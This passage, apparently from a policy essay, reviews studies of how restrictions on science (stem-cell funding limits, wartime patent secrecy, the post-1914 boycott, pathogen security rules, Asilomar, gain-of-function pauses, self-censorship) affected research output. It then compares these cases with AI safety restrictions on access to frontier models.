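By this kind of measure, American stem-cell research was 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below from 2004 to 2007. The gap was no longer statistically significant in 2007 itself. The August policy can't explain much of the 2001 shortfall, because papers usually take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues suspect that scientists were already holding back after the 2000 election, when nobody knew what the new government would allow. They can't separate the effect of this uncertainty from that of the policy.

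Scientists at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but those elsewhere did not. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006, while state money was slow to arrive. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. The restriction therefore did the most lasting harm to scientists who had neither rich donors nor partners abroad.

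These figures measure America's position. The loss to the world was probably smaller, because discoveries that America missed could still be made in other countries. The estimated effect also depends on the comparison group. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison instead of RNA interference, they found a significant shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. Either the policy also disrupted that research, or the main estimate is too high.

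### Patents kept secret in wartime

American stem-cell scientists could still read everything published in their field. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office barred inventors from publishing at all if it thought disclosure might harm public safety or defence. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes how patent examiners sent sensitive applications to a special office, where staff from four agencies reviewed them. If any agency recommended secrecy, the office ordered it. The inventor could not appeal and faced up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention.

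The office issued more than 11,000 orders, or about one for every 25 applications. The government lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945, leaving fewer than 800 in force, mostly on nuclear energy.

Officials picked out important inventions to keep secret, so secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Comparing these two groups would therefore make secrecy appear to have encouraged later inventors. Gross instead compared patents that had been secret for different lengths of time. A secrecy order delayed an application from 1940 or 1941 by about two and a half years on average, but one from 1945 by almost nothing.

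Patents that stayed secret for longer were less likely to receive citations. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which draws on an earlier version of Gross's study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940, which had stayed secret longer. Inventions from the two years may have differed in other ways, but Gross looked more closely and concluded that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing.

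The orders also changed what companies worked on. Firms that received many secrecy orders in a technical area were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the government lifted the orders. Small firms and firms without government research contracts accounted for most of the effect. A firm that stops patenting may still be inventing things and keeping them as trade secrets. Gross thinks this explanation is less likely because large firms, which would find it easier to switch to trade secrets, were less affected.

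Secrecy kept some products off the market too. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for chemical terms that first appeared in patents during the war. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant.

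The policy also seems to have kept the information secret, as intended. New technical terms from secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in books until after the war.

### Losing contact after 1914

The First World War restricted exchange much more widely, because it separated scientists in every subject from colleagues on the other side. Scientists on the two sides denounced one another in 1914, as Merton described. Allied scientists then organised a boycott of German and Austrian colleagues, which officially ended only in June 1926.

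Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used Harvard librarians' stamps on journals to measure how long the journals took to arrive. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days before World War I, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

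The share of scientists' citations that went to recent work from the other side soon fell by about 85 per cent, relative to citations of research from their own country. Ignorance of the new work explains this drop better than a political refusal to cite enemies, because scientists continued to cite the enemy's pre-war papers about as much as before.

Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading research from enemy countries, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on leading research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' annual output of papers in top journals fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on enemy research also produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

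The war could also have disrupted biochemistry in other ways. The result held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom were developing weapons, and when they allowed for changes that affected whole fields or one side of the war. Scientists who had depended on enemy research were also no more likely to have died than other scientists. These checks make lost contact a convincing explanation, although no analysis of publication records can rule out every other effect of the war.

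The most useful result for the debate about AI is that scientists who had depended on the most-cited 1 per cent of papers suffered at least twice as large a decline as those who had depended on the top 3 or 5 per cent. In the maze experiments, the kind of information missing from the archive mattered more than the amount, and the same seems to have been true here. A restriction that removes only a few results can do a lot of harm if they are the best ones.

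### Cheaper access to engineered mice

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) examined what happened when scientists gained access to a research tool. Biologists used genetically engineered mice to study diseases such as cancer, but the chemical company DuPont enforced strong patent rights over some of these mice. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, reached agreements that made certain mice cheaper for academics to use.

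Murray and colleagues linked each kind of mouse to the paper describing it. They compared later research using the mice covered by the agreements with research using other engineered mice. Research using the newly available mice increased significantly, and most of the increase came from scientists taking a wider variety of research paths.

The agreements also attracted researchers who had not used these mice before. Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, which is evidence against one argument for strict control, that people will stop making new tools if they can't charge for them.

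If opening access to a tool increases the variety of research, restricting access may reduce it. Scientists already using the tool may keep publishing at much the same rate, while those who would have tried something different never start, so counting papers would understate the loss. But the restriction on the mice was commercial, so the study is better evidence of how patents hinder science than of how safety restrictions do.

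### Security rules for dangerous pathogens

After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress tightened the safety rules on who could possess, use and transfer dangerous pathogens. Biologists could continue their work if they registered, passed security checks and kept careful records.

Dias and colleagues (2010) compared research on anthrax and the Ebola virus with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover. They found little sign that the rules had driven people out of the field. The number of papers increased markedly after 2002, more organisations took part, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions. However, individual authors entered and left the field more quickly than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

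The main change was a higher cost per paper. According to *Pathogen Security*, a million dollars of funding produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and three afterwards. The number for Ebola fell from 14 to six. The number for *Klebsiella*, which was not regulated, also fell, from 26 to 17. If anthrax and Ebola research would otherwise have followed the same trend as *Klebsiella* research, the rules made an anthrax paper about 3.7 times as expensive and an Ebola paper about 1.5 times as expensive.

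That is a large assumption, because the US government greatly increased its spending on biodefence after the attacks, and money for new laboratories or expensive animal experiments does not quickly produce papers. *Pathogen Security* points out that Dias and colleagues did not account for the kind of research being done, so they can't attribute the whole increase to the rules. The large difference between anthrax and Ebola, which faced the same rules, also suggests that the rules were not the only cause.

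In *Bioterrorism*, an editorial in *mBio*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2011) argued that American oversight of biology was working well and that only "intellectual and fiscal resources" limited the pace of discovery. This can be reconciled with the study, because if rules make each paper more expensive, scientists will experience them as a shortage of money.

### Asilomar

Both sides of the AI debate cite the history of recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Because the virus caused tumours in rodents, colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

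In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that the dangers were possible rather than demonstrated, and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

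About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk. In 1976 the NIH turned this idea into rules for the scientists it funded. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the NIH banned a few experiments altogether. It relaxed the rules substantially from 1978 as evidence of safety accumulated, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions.

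Defenders of precaution like this story because scientists acted before anyone was hurt, paused for only about seven months, and loosened the rules as they learned more. Biotechnology then flourished. The rules were also graded, which let most research continue while strictly limiting the most worrying experiments.

Critics point out that the feared disasters never happened, even after the NIH relaxed the rules. James Watson, a discoverer of DNA's structure who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the moratorium. The rules also made research harder for years after the pause ended. In 1978 a Harvard team had to fly to a high-security laboratory in England to try to produce human insulin in bacteria. A rival team working with the company Genentech avoided the strict rules for human DNA by building the insulin gene from chemicals, and succeeded that year. The restriction blocked one path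 to the discovery but left another open, as could have happened with molecule D in the earlier drug example.

The good outcome does not prove that the Asilomar pause was a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm, and that a pause would have prevented it but done 8 units of harm itself. The pause would be worthwhile, because it would prevent 10 units of expected harm, but 99 times out of 100 it would look unnecessary afterwards. The growth of biotechnology does not prove that the pause did little harm, because nobody knows how fast the field would have grown without it. Both sides can keep citing Asilomar partly because it had no comparison group.

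### The pause on gain-of-function research

A later dispute concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new abilities. The controversial experiments make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, often to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin created forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. US government advisers asked that the papers omit key details, then changed their minds, and the papers appeared in 2012.

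In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It also asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but the NIH later allowed at least ten to continue because it decided that stopping them was unnecessary or would do too much harm. Some of the halted scientists had been adapting the MERS virus to infect mice so that they could test vaccines and drugs on infected animals.

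The government ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for proposals that might create a potential pandemic pathogen. A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025, but on 5 May President Donald Trump signed the executive order that current policy is based on. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended that funding elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, and they missed the deadline. Meanwhile, the NIH suspended dozens of projects.

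The harm these pauses did to research is hard to measure because only a few laboratories do the work, and they publish too few papers for the methods that Furman and colleagues used. But the stem-cell case suggests that uncertainty can discourage research even before a policy takes effect, and a virologist who doesn't know what the next rule will prohibit has good reason to study a different virus.

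### What scientists decide not to study

For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Kempner, Perlis and Merz conducted 10 pilot interviews and 41 longer ones, asking researchers at prestigious American universities about work they had held back. The researchers studied computer science, genetics, neuroscience, cell and molecular biology, sociology, industrial psychology, and drug and alcohol abuse.

About half of the researchers felt constrained by formal limits such as laws and funding rules. CBS News reports that even more said unspoken rules affected what they studied or how they studied it. Several avoided experiments on dogs and other higher mammals because they feared animal-rights activists. One said, "I would like to lunatic-proof my life as much as possible."

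Informal limits, such as a feeling that a topic will cause trouble, are harder to challenge than formal ones because they can't be repealed. Scientists who disliked the stem-cell policy could read it, argue against it and wait for a new president to change it. HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* notes that formal rules are at least open to political change.

The interviews with 41 people from leading departments show that self-censorship happens in many fields, but they can't show how common it is or what science loses as a result. Jon Merz said the study was not designed to measure how widespread the constraints were, adding, "We don't know really what's not being done."

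Kempner later approached 157 scientists whose work had been drawn into a 2003 political dispute over NIH grants. Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?* reports that more than half of the 82 who answered a survey said they left words such as "AIDS" and "needle exchange" out of funding requests. One had left academic research and another had moved abroad. Leaving out a word is much less serious than dropping a project, because the scientist can do the same research under a less explicit title. But it makes the work harder for others to find, and anyone tracking the topic by keyword would overestimate how much research had disappeared.

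Most of these scientists feared political attacks or protests, whereas AI researchers who keep quiet for safety reasons worry about harming other people. In an interview for Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023), the behavioural scientist Cory Clark said that self-censorship to prevent harm could be laudable if scientists could accurately predict the effects of their findings, but she doubted that they could. Polanyi made a similar point about predicting benefits. Scientists who can't predict the harm from a result also can't be sure that publishing it is harmless.

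### Comparing the restrictions with AI

The table sorts the studies with comparison groups by the type of restriction.

| Type | Change | Compared with | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Limits on US stem-cell funding, 2001 | RNA interference research | US research 59% below the expected level in 2002–2003, 29% in 2004–2007 | No significant gap by 2007 |
| Secrecy | Orders on US patents, 1940–1945 | Patents secret for less time; firms with fewer orders | About 13% fewer citations for 1940 patents than for 1945 ones; firms left affected areas | Firms' shift lasted until at least 1960 |
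| Access closed | War and boycott after 1914 | Scientists who relied on research from home | About 30% fewer papers in the example of US biochemists | Boycott ended in 1926 |
| Access opened | Cheaper use of engineered mice, late 1990s | Engineered mice outside the agreements | More research, along more varied paths | Agreements had no wartime-style end date |
| Paperwork | Pathogen security rules, 2002 | *Klebsiella* research | Cost per paper up about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola, after allowing for the trend in *Klebsiella* | Average for the years after 2002 |

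The secrecy orders are the closest match to an AI laboratory's decision to withhold a result. In both cases a few people decide in private, and scientists who might have used the result cannot appeal. The pathogen rules resemble trusted-access programmes, since both check who people are before letting them do sensitive work. Judging by the pathogen rules, such a programme could keep a field growing but make each project more expensive, which small laboratories can least afford. The stem-cell policy resembles a classifier that blocks some biology requests, because it closed one route and left others open to scientists with money or well-placed colleagues.

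The biochemists' losses are relevant to frontier models because the harm was greatest for people who had depended on the best work, although no AI safety measure has cut researchers off from one another as thoroughly as the war did. If the same applies to tools, scientists could lose a lot when a company restricts its best model, even if they can use every other model freely. However, Iaria and colleagues studied access to published findings, which differ somewhat from a model's answers.

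AI differs from these cases in who owns the tools. The US government imposed the secrecy orders and could lift nearly all of them in one day. If a government or company dropped every AI safety rule tomorrow, the weights of the leading models would still be private property. AI researchers also could not easily copy the ways stem-cell scientists got around federal limits. Harvard could build a stem-cell institute with $50 million in donations, but training a leading AI model costs several times as much. The mice are a more hopeful example, because a public funder negotiated better terms for academics with the owner of the mice. A funder could try to do the same for access to AI models.

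AI researchers also rediscover results much faster. Students rebuilt GPT-2 in about six months, whereas American stem-cell research took roughly six years to recover. A single restriction in AI may end before it does much damage. But if every new model comes with new restrictions, the affected scientists could always be one model behind, and a study of any one restriction would miss most of the loss.

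None of these studies measured how much harm a restriction prevented. There was often little to measure, since the restrictions on stem-cell funding and engineered mice were not meant to prevent accidents. For pathogen security, the benefit would be attacks that did not happen, which researchers cannot detect by counting papers. Gross came closest by showing that wartime secrecy kept new technical terms out of print, but that finding does not show whether Germany or Japan would have built anything with the information.
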